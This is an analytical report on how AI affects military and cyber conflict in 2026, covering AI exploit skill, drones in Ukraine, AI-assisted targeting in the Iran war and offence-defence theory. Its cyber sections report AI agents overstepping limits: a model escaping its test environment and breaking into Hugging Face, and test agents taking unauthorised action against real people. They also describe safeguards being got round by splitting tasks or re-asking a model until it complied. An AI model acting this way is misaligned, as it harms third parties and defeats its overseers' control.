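AI systems have cyber attack skill regardless of any policy on weapons, because only a limit on AI development could have prevented it. A government that imposed such a limit would also have to give up better programming and research tools.

Policy had more effect on access. Cheng and colleagues write that Mythos Preview's skill at exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for releasing it through Project Glasswing rather than to everyone. In a risk report that April, Anthropic stated that its own staff had used the model heavily from the start. Outside the company, it went to organisations such as Mozilla, Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud business so that they could repair their software first. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including Mythos Preview, did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three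 weeks. Attackers can no longer use the repaired flaws, at least on machines that have installed the updates.

Anthropic could not control when cyber attack skill would become available elsewhere. In AISI's May results, GPT-5.5 finished the simulation The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview, though Epoch AI rates GPT-5.5 well behind Mythos Preview at developing exploits. By July, four publicly released closed models had finished the simulation.

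Companies that sell such models to the public rely on safeguards, mainly software that detects and blocks dangerous requests. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, the company blocked nothing for the trusted defenders who had access. For later models on general sale, it planned to block most requests for exploits. It has since set up a programme to verify defenders, so that it can be stricter with everyone else. AISI disabled OpenAI's safeguards for the Zero Energy tests, so an ordinary customer should find the Astra models less helpful than AISI did.

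Safeguards are imperfect even on closed models. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which the attackers used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of the work, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of research on how fast AI hacking is improving. The attackers split the operation into smaller tasks. The developer of a closed model can at least ban such users and strengthen its filters afterwards, which it can't do once it has published the model's parameters.

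### How soon open-weight models catch up

The best available estimate, from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), is that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short exercises, but only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on simulated networks.

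Other figures are similar. The summary of research on AI hacking puts GLM-5, an earlier model, 5.7 months behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general AI ability since January 2026.

AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict how quickly open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, whose Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish its parameters by the end of that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, little more than three months after Mythos Preview first did so. But on ExploitBench it never ran code of its choice, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Open-weight models may therefore catch up sooner at working through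 a weakly defended network than at writing difficult exploits.

GPT-6 Astra existed by late September 2026. If the lag of 4 to 7 months also held for Zero Energy, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between about late January and late April 2027. The NCSC itself expects open-weight models to have this capability at some point in 2027.

Refusals will do little to slow misuse after that. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused, so AISI asked again until it complied. Cost is not much of a barrier either. AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with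 V4-Pro.

Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it is too late to keep these capabilities from malicious users. That is probably right over a year or two, but even a few months' delay helps defenders who repair their systems quickly. The NCSC now wants organisations to fix flaws in exposed systems within hours.

### Who decides to attack

A state that can download a capable model has latent capability, but it still has to get into the enemy's network, avoid detection and decide that an attack is worth the risk of retaliation. Some governments seem to have decided it is. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes reports that suspected Chinese actors used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. The attribution is unconfirmed, and Booz Allen is a defence contractor that wants the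 United States to spend more on such tools. The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

These forecasts are about what governments will choose to do, and governments can choose differently. They can forbid attacks on hospitals or power grids, require a senior official to approve each operation, or threaten to retaliate. Such measures may still be useful even if offensive capability rises regardless of policy, but they would then have to work among states that all have the means to attack.

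AI agents have also attacked real targets without anyone intending it. According to Booz Allen, a model escaped its test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. An armed force that trains agents to attack could have the same kind of accident, and the country attacked might not believe it was accidental. Testers can reduce the risk by isolating the agents, as AISI did when it ran Zero Energy with no internet connection.

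## How civilian AI reaches the battlefield

A model that can break into networks needs little more than a computer to run on. To destroy a lorry or a radar, an armed force must combine AI with a weapon, people who can operate it and accurate information about the target. Civilian technology has reached the battlefield by two main routes. In Ukraine, engineers used image recognition and cheap chips to guide small drones. In the United States, companies turned general tools for combining data, and later language models, into software that lists targets.

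### Drones that finish their own attack

The typical attack drone in Ukraine is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small explosive-carrying aircraft that a pilot steers using video from its camera. The video and the pilot's commands usually travel by radio, so an enemy who jams the signal can send the drone off course just before it reaches its target.

"Last-mile targeting" is the main answer that uses AI. The pilot clicks on an object on the screen while the link works, and software keeps steering the drone towards it if the link fails. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares this to the focus tracking that good cameras have had for years. Simple software follows a patch of pixels and may lose a vehicle that drives into shadow, but software trained to recognise vehicles can keep tracking it.

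The components are cheap or free. A Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, makes a vision module for about $70, and Ukrainian developers rely heavily on free image-recognition programs such as YOLOv8. The company's founder says its products raised one brigade's hit rate from 20% to 80%, though this result is preliminary and comes from the seller.

AI guidance came into wide use on FPV drones in 2025. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that it spread in 2026 to larger fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. *Smart weapons*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, explains that drones can also navigate without satellite signals by comparing the ground below with stored maps. The ministry says its forces use more than 70 AI systems to strike targets, and it wants every drone at the front to have AI.

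The ministry has also tested guidance modules from seven companies, as described in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies succeeded in at least two of three attempts.

The modules were all tested in the same scenario with one kind of target, so the test is weak evidence of how well they handle camouflage. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, says automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because of camouflage, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026).

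### How much of Ukraine's drone war uses AI

Most figures on the drone war come from the Ukrainian government, which wants to show that it is using foreign aid well. Its general staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026 and attributed 32,739 of them, about 71%, to drones, according to Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). In May, a Kyiv think-tank analyst who once worked for the defence ministry similarly estimated 70 to 80%. Kyiv Independent's *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October, Madyar says* (2026) quotes that estimate but notes that nobody can independently verify Russia's losses.

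Other official figures measure different things. In February, the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, attributed about 60% of the damage from all Ukrainian fire to drones and 40% to artillery, the news agency UNIAN reported. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, put drones at 95% of battlefield strikes in September.

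Ukrainian units earn points for hits they can prove on video and exchange the points for drones and other equipment. The video requirement makes it harder to invent a hit, but the reward gives crews a reason to claim doubtful ones. Artillery crews may also have less footage of their hits. Even so, all these figures put drones above half, so it is fairly safe to conclude that drones do most of the damage.

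None of the figures shows how much of the damage depends on AI. The ministry says that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold between the start of 2026 and its test of the modules, but it gives no starting number. They could have grown from 1% of all successful strikes to 10%, or from a much smaller share.

In air defence, AI still assisted only a small share of interceptions in mid-2026. Varenikova reports in *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia* that SkyFall, which makes interceptor drones, had counted dozens of AI-assisted attacks on Russia's long-range Shahed-type drones since November 2025, among thousands of interceptions overall.

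AI also has a simple competitor in the drone that trails a fibre-optic cable and so has no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

Full autonomy is rarer still. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that AI improves particular functions, such as navigation and tracking, but that the systems typically do not find, select and attack targets on their own. Drones need onboard computers because autonomy is most useful where they cannot connect to a data centre. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that the software can tell a tank from a person but cannot tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

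Accounts conflict on how the Hornet, one of the newer long-range drones, selects its targets. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites a weapons expert at the publisher Janes, who told the BBC that Ukraine can send hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area and let AI direct them onto targets as they find them. That would make the Hornet an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. But according to the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg, a former Ukrainian drone operator who now analyses lessons from the war told Business Insider that the Hornet uses target lock and that people still choose the targets. Both accounts could be right if crews can choose between the two modes. In that case, an outsider could not tell from the drone itself whether a person had picked the target.

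Russia is also relying more on software. In UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, says Russian forces already attack Kyiv with AI-equipped Geran drones, Russia's version of the Shahed. But he adds that automatic target recognition still makes many errors.

### From drone footage to target lists

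Project Maven also started with image recognition, but used it to help analysts rather than to steer weapons. The Maven Smart System combines the image recognition results with other data in several steps.

1. Software labels objects in satellite images and drone footage.
2. The system places them on one map with radar data, intercepted signals and existing intelligence records.
3. It ranks possible targets and recommends weapons for striking them.
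4. A person decides whether to attack.
5. After the strike, the system helps assess the damage and update the list.

Little of this is military in itself. A delivery company could use similar methods to track its lorries and decide which to send first. Language models allowed the system to handle written work as well as images and maps. According to Military Times, Anthropic's Claude ranked targets by importance within Maven and drafted legal justifications for strikes, at a time when the Pentagon was disputing Claude's terms of use. Military Times puts Palantir's contract for Maven at $1.3 billion.

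Military Times also cites Pentagon data showing that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time. If that rate held in war, human reviewers would have many mistakes to catch. But the figure covers only recognising objects in images, so it doesn't apply to a building that analysts put on a list years ago.

Israel's Lavender applied a similar approach to people. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists in 2024 that it marked individuals in Gaza as suspected militants. The Israeli military disputes this and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, list Lavender alongside Maven as a deployed system. They want stricter oversight of any AI that advises on lethal force, even if a human approves each attack.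 Their concern is stronger for lists of people, because a reviewer can compare a building with a recent photograph but cannot quickly check whether someone is a fighter.

### What AI did in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). US forces reportedly hit more targets in four days than they had in six months against the Islamic State group (Australian Institute of International Affairs, *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*). The White House said the 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days included 2,000 command centres and 1,450 industrial sites.

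It is less clear how many of these targets the software found. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. But *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and that thousands of people had built up the lists of fixed targets over decades. Both accounts can be true if Claude mainly ranked sites already on those lists. In that case, AI mostly sped up planning, and the United States could have struck many of the same places more slowly without it.

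The best-documented error is the strike on the girls' school in the city of Minab on the first day. O'Connor puts the dead at 156, including 120 children, while UN and Iranian officials count at least 168. The building had once stood inside a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces, but by 2016 a wall separated it from the base.

An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that this database dates from the 1980s and still depends on manual entries, and that its automated replacement is years late. Reviewers looked at the site several times, but nobody corrected the record.

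Former military officials told Albergotti that humans were to blame, and that AI would probably not have made this mistake because an internet search could have revealed the school. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, reports that officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation named other causes, including compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. None of the published accounts shows that software chose the school by itself.

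These explanations are compatible. The false record was older than the software, but planners who have to approve hundreds of strikes in a day have less time to question a record. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up this type of error if it only copies existing military tasks. AI could also check every target against public maps and flag a school. Lewis says armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

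The effect on the whole war is harder to judge. By July, the US commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the target list. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers that used the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, thinks leaders confused the speed and number of strikes with victory.

A target list is also useful only while there are weapons left to strike the targets. The war ran down American stocks of Tomahawk missiles, and the US Navy asked for a 1,200% increase in production. The Australian Institute of International Affairs adds there is no evidence that the targeting software caused the extra demand for missiles.

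Ferguson draws the opposite lesson from the same result. He argues that the United States used too little AI, and that tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day would have found and destroyed far more Iranian launchers. No country has used coordinated drones on that scale, so his claim is untested. To judge what Maven contributed, outsiders would need to know how many targets analysts would have missed without it and how often strikes hit the wrong target. The Pentagon has not published either figure.

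### Similar access, different forces

Drone production suggests that civilian AI does not turn into military power automatically, and that countries with the same technology can have different forces. Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. TechRadar's *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* reports a slightly lower figure from independent analysts, about 4 million for all flying and naval drones. UA.NEWS's *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) cites a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament who says the plan for 2026 is 8 to 9 million FPV drones.

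| Country | Drones a year | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | About 4 million in 2025 | Independent analysts, in TechRadar |
| Russia | 1.2 to 1.8 million | Ukrainian intelligence, in TechRadar |
| China | About 2 million, mostly basic civilian models | General estimate, in TechRadar |
| China | 8 to 15 million expected in 2026 | Ferguson |
| United States | 300,000 military drones by 2027 (a target) | Pentagon plan, in Ferguson |

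The two Chinese figures differ so much that they probably count different kinds of drone. The evidence for a contrast between Ukraine and the United States is much stronger. American companies build many of the world's best AI models, yet the Pentagon has had to order 1,320 attack drones from a Ukrainian manufacturer. Ukraine had more reason to hurry because it was fighting an invasion, but it still had to sign contracts and build factories. Its procurement agency ordered 5.5 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026).

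Ukraine and Russia have more similar needs, but they made different choices. According to Gwara Media, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist, says Ukraine also has strong AI specialists, but they concentrate on images from reconnaissance drones. Russia put AI into attack drones such as the V2U, which struck petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. The Kyiv Independent found no chance that Ukraine would soon let its long-range drones choose their own targets, because those drones spend so long over Russian cities.

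### Obstacles that policy can remove

Besides production, another obstacle is getting good data, which is harder to buy than chips. Ukraine's defence ministry gives companies access to 5 million labelled images from the battlefield. Varenikova reports that SkyFall trained its interceptor on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions and could never have launched enough decoys to produce as much footage. A country at peace would struggle to stage enough footage for every target it wanted to train on.

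A government could ask Ukraine for data, as Britain did in a deal to develop drone swarms, but data from one war may not suit another. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Ukraine's footage also comes mostly from cheap analogue cameras, which limits what software can learn from it.

Training and doctrine (an armed force's agreed way of fighting) take longer to change than software. Ukraine made its drone units a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Syrskyi told journalists that the branch's share of the damage to Russian forces had grown from 4% in summer 2025 to 33% by February 2026. Between September and November 2026 it flew more than 710,000 missions, according to UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026). These are the branch's own figures, but few other armed forces could give their crews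 nearly as much practice. Russia has also had to adapt, and has largely stopped using tanks in assaults because drones can spot and destroy them so easily.

Procurement rules help determine how quickly useful products reach soldiers. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, lists the usual obstacles as opaque and burdensome purchasing, competition from commercial investors, and public distrust of military work. Ukraine avoids some of these through its points system, which lets units choose their own equipment from an online marketplace. A unit can drop a module that doesn't work without waiting for the ministry to cancel a contract. The drawback is that points reward what crews can count, and a strike that avoids harming civilians earns no extra points unless the ministry decides it should.

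Countries that buy their AI from an ally also depend on that ally's policy. Ariga, a researcher at the Japan Institute of International Affairs, argues in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026) that allies that build on American AI will rely on the United States for updates and maintenance, as they already do for the F-35 fighter. If American policy changed, an ally's capable system could be poorly maintained a year later, even if the ally's own policy stayed the same.

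### Chip controls and open-weight models

Export controls on chips have a better chance of slowing a rival's most advanced AI than of keeping image recognition out of its drones. A drone module needs only one small processor, which a trader can easily resell, while training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres, which are much harder to hide.

In June 2026, Ukrainian officers who had examined captured weapons said that all of Russia's air attack weapons still contained foreign components and that the AI in its drones depended on foreign electronics (Censor.NET, *AI implementation and booby traps*, 2026). Four years of wartime sanctions had not cut off the supply, but Russia had not found its own replacements either, so better enforcement might still raise its costs. The officers have an interest in that conclusion because Ukraine wants tighter sanctions.

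Ferguson thinks the controls on China failed because American and European companies undermined them, and that China's AI industry can now sustain itself. It is hard to say how much the controls delayed China, because nobody can observe how far it would have got without them. Even strict controls would not restrict access to models that anyone can already download.

Armed forces on both sides have tried such models. Chinese military researchers built ChatBIT, a tool for military questions, on an early version of Meta's Llama, although Meta barred military use at the time. The American company Scale AI built Defense Llama from the same family of models. In a survey of systems up to 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues list both as demonstrated but not deployed. ChatBIT shows that a licence could not stop China's armed forces from adapting an American model, but not that Chinese units rely on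 one. Chinese companies have since published strong open-weight models of their own, so an American decision to stop releasing them would make little difference to China's army.

An open-weight model also gives an army more independence, because the army can run it on its own secret network and the developer cannot switch it off. The army still has to connect the model to sensors, weapons and reliable records, as the United States had to do with Claude. Bego thinks a fall in AI investment could shift attention from the most advanced models to cheaper open ones, which would help China and smaller countries compete on how well they use AI.

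Image-recognition code, cheap vision modules and open-weight models will reach almost any armed force that wants them, whatever democracies decide. Mass production, combat data, trained crews and up-to-date target records depend on a government deciding to pay for them and keep them going. Governments also decide how much time people get to check a target and whether software may choose one on its own.

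## Whether AI favours the attacker

AI has given armed forces models that can break into computer networks and cheap guided drones. Both strengthen offence, but attacking becomes easier only if defence improves less. Suppose the price of an attack drone halves while the price of the interceptor that stops it falls by three quarters. Both sides can then afford more weapons, but the offence-defence balance has moved towards the defender.

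### Jervis's four cases

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the offence-defence balance affects both arms races and crises. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attack, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one. Each response is then smaller than the last, and the race dies out. In a crisis, if striking first brings an advantage, a state that expects war has a reason to start it, even if it wants nothing from its neighbour.

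Leaders act on their beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage, and those beliefs can be wrong. Before 1914, European leaders remembered Bismarck's quick victories and expected another short war, so each side hurried to mobilise first. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thought that leaders who had known this would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

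His other variable is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming others, and an aggressor reveals its intentions by the weapons it buys. Combining the two variables gives four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive weapons look alike | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm like aggressors and have reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close. | The security dilemma is milder, and peaceful states can often be safe together. Most of history is like this. |
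| States can tell them apart | There is no security dilemma, but aggression is possible. An aggressor's purchases give warning. | Doubly stable. States can defend themselves without threatening others. |

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that a greater advantage for attackers doesn't always make states worse off. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they pay for large forces to deter each other and still fight large wars when deterrence fails. When attackers have a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. That reasoning doesn't apply to nuclear weapons, which can make even a very short war ruinous.

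### What happens when both sides do more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled invasions and software attacks in which attacker and defender both increase their efforts. In their models, these increases help the attacker at first and the defender later. AI can act roughly like an increase in effort, because it multiplies the drones an army can send or the flaws a security team can find.

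Take a program with 10 unknown flaws. An attacker and a defender search it separately, and each unit of effort finds one flaw at random. The defender repairs everything it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If there are N flaws, the attacker's effort is A and the defender's is D (neither more than N), the attacker can expect to end up with this many usable flaws:

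A × (N − D) / N

Suppose a system has ten flaws and each unit of effort finds one at random. With one unit of effort each, the attacker finds one flaw and there is a 90% chance that the defender missed it, so the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws on average. With five units each, the attacker finds five and can expect to keep half of them, or 2.5. With ten units each, the defender has found every flaw and the attacker has none left to use.

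| Effort by each side | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 4.55 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

The last column changes one of Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumptions, and the advantage no longer shifts to the defender. Better search tools therefore help defenders in the long run only if repairs keep up.

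The result also depends on whether both sides find the same flaws. They will tend to if they use similar AI tools, and this overlap helps the defender. The model also assumes that no new flaws are added during the search. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that AI coding assistants can introduce vulnerabilities into widely used software, so defenders may never finish finding them all.

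Garfinkel and Dafoe expect missile defence to work differently. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, stops 80% of them and is hit by the rest. Ten missiles produce two hits and a hundred produce twenty, even though the ship also has ten times as many interceptors. A wall of interceptors around the ship wouldn't solve this, because they would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and attack several intruders in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it plausible but far from certain that very large numbers of drones would eventually favour the defender.

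### Deadlock or breakthrough on land

An invading army usually has to break through a defended line. A common rule of thumb is that it needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. When both armies are small, the attacker can mass its troops against a thinly held point. As both grow, the defender can hold every point strongly enough to prevent a breakthrough.

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with a defensive line that has ten points of attack. An attacker needs a two-to-one advantage to break through at a point, and no more than one unit of troops is useful at each. If each side has three units, the equivalent of 1.2 units gets through, but if each has five, none does.

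Drones seem to help the defender in this model. They watch the front, which makes it hard for an attacker to gather troops in secret. They also make crowding more dangerous, which lowers the number of troops an attacker can usefully put in one place. If that number fell by half, the defender in the example could close the line with 2.5 units instead of five. Russia's move away from tank assaults in Ukraine is consistent with this. The large share of casualties that drones cause is weaker evidence, because drones kill both attackers and defenders.

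Drones might also help an attacker break through. They can hit supply lorries, reserves and drone crews far behind the front, and troops without supplies can't hold a line for long. An army that destroyed most of its enemy's drones in one sector might be able to mass troops there again. Earlier deadlocks have ended. Between the world wars, Britain and France expected defence to keep dominating, while Germany, which wanted to change the borders, put its money and attention into finding a way round it and developed Blitzkrieg. If Scharre is right that finding the best use of AI matters more than having it first, today's deadlock could end in a similar way.

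The evidence so far suggests deadlock on the ground. It is moderately strong for drones but weak for AI, because nobody has shown how much of the drones' effect depends on AI. Most of the evidence also comes from one war between two armies that both have large numbers of drones. An army with few drones might collapse quickly against one with thousands.

Long-range bombardment probably follows the missile pattern more closely, so a country could be very hard to invade and still easy to hit. Drones at the front fit Jervis's milder case, where defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive weapons look alike, since the same drone can guard a trench or attack one. Interceptors that only target other drones are easier to recognise as defensive, though they can also protect an advancing army.

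### Finding flaws and fixing them

In cyber conflict, attackers choose whom to strike and when, and they need to succeed only once. Defenders design the network, can watch what happens inside it and can prepare to recover. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Lohn concluded that AI would strengthen some, weaken others and leave some unchanged, and found no single answer to which side it would help.

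Attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a vulnerability in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2024 the average was minus one day, meaning that attacks began before a patch was available, and Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts it at about minus seven days for 2025. Faster patching can't stop those attacks unless defenders also find the flaws sooner.

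Organisations have become slower at installing patches. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 in 2025, according to a Verizon report cited by SecurityWeek (2026). Organisations fully patched only 26% of the flaws listed by the US government as used by attackers, down from 38%, and the typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to patch. These figures predate Mythos, so defenders were already behind when it arrived.

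Since then, AI has found flaws much faster than people have repaired them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of open-source software and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. This figure understates the eventual repair rate because some reports were only days old. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, and these may include false alarms, although reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they did check. But users may not have installed the patches that do exist.

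Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, says that some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked the company to slow down. It also says that serious bugs took two weeks on average to patch, but that average necessarily excludes bugs that were still unpatched.

AI can help software owners find and fix flaws in their own code faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. AI can also write patches. In the final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the teams' AI systems together found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, or about four fifths of those they found. Much of the delay in fixing flaws therefore seems to come from people having to check, approve and install patches, and companies and governments can spend money to speed up that work.

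Releasing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Mythos Preview did well at turning already patched flaws into working exploits, so networks that update late may now be in more danger. Hospitals often update late because interrupting their systems could harm patients.

Several recent papers model this contest mathematically. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats repairs as a queue, in which faster discovery stops helping once reports arrive more quickly than staff can handle them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gives an example of the opposite problem, in which defenders patch faster with AI but don't discover flaws fast enough, so the number of exploits grows without limit. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds that the number of openings rises substantially if AI speeds up attackers fourfold and defenders don't use it. The results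 depend on the speeds of discovery, repair and attack, which these models can't predict.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents that attacked and defended systems in live contests. When defenders had to keep their services running, their success rate did not differ significantly from the attackers' rate of breaking in. This is somewhat encouraging for defenders, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the sides were equal, and the contests left out most of the bureaucracy that delays repairs in a real organisation.

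Data on actual attacks are also less alarming than the number of new flaws suggests. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compared the first half of 2026 with the previous six months. The number of published flaws rose by 45%, but the number newly known to have been exploited rose by only 10%. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. That is about the same rate as for other flaws, but it is weak evidence about flaws that attackers find with AI and keep secret. Evidence of exploitation also often takes months to appear.

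Rapid7 (2026) reports a bigger increase in newly exploited vulnerabilities, of up to 40%, for the second quarter of 2026. Rapid7 and VulnCheck, Garrity's employer, both sell security services, and they probably count different flaws over different periods. But Rapid7 also found that disclosures of serious flaws had doubled in a year, so exploitation grew more slowly than disclosure in both companies' data.

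Defenders can gain by sharing what they detect. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models attackers that adapt their AI to whatever defences they meet, and a defender that has to spread its effort thinly across many systems. If a warning from one system improves detection on all the others, the attacker no longer benefits from having more systems to choose from. Bono expects organisations to share too little, because each bears the burden of its own contribution while everyone benefits.

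Moderately firm evidence suggests that AI currently helps attackers against organisations that are slow to fix security flaws. It is much less certain that defenders will win in the long run, because that depends on fixes catching up with the discovery of flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the balance will depend partly on policy choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards.

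Until defenders can repair software flaws as fast as attackers find them, cyber conflict between states resembles Jervis's doubly dangerous case. Outsiders can't tell whether a state's AI agents are meant for defence or attack. An exploit also becomes useless once the target repairs the flaw, so its owner has a reason to use it early.

### Submarines and warning systems

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, meaning that a state hit by a surprise attack must still have enough weapons to devastate the attacker. Submarines are the best guarantee of this because they are so hard to find. Jervis thought that a world in which both superpowers relied on hidden submarines would be doubly stable, since missiles launched from one side's submarines could not destroy the other's. He thought it unlikely that hunting submarines would work well enough to give attack the advantage.

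A first strike to disarm a nuclear rival is unlikely to succeed, but AI might improve its chances, as Amodei fears. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) extends the worry to missiles and warheads, and argues that autonomous weapons could quickly disable the systems leaders use to command their nuclear forces. A state that feared losing its weapons might keep them ready to launch at short notice and treat ambiguous signals as an attack.

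It would also struggle to adapt in time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines will take from 2020 to 2031 to build, and that the class should serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. A new way of analysing sensor data could arrive much sooner.

The main argument against this fear is that a disarming strike has to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all ten only about 35% of the time. Even at 99% each, at least one submarine survives about one time in ten, and a single submarine could destroy several cities. The attacker would also have to hit any bombers and land-based missiles at nearly the same moment, without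 having rehearsed the whole operation against a real enemy. The defender can use AI as well, for example to work out where its submarines are most exposed.

This argument is weaker if the chances are not independent. One method that worked against every submarine could expose the whole fleet. Missile defence could then stop the few weapons that survived. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that the superpowers limited such defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because they could upset deterrence. Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis suggests that missile defence gets harder as numbers grow, but a strike that destroyed most of the missiles would leave far fewer to stop.

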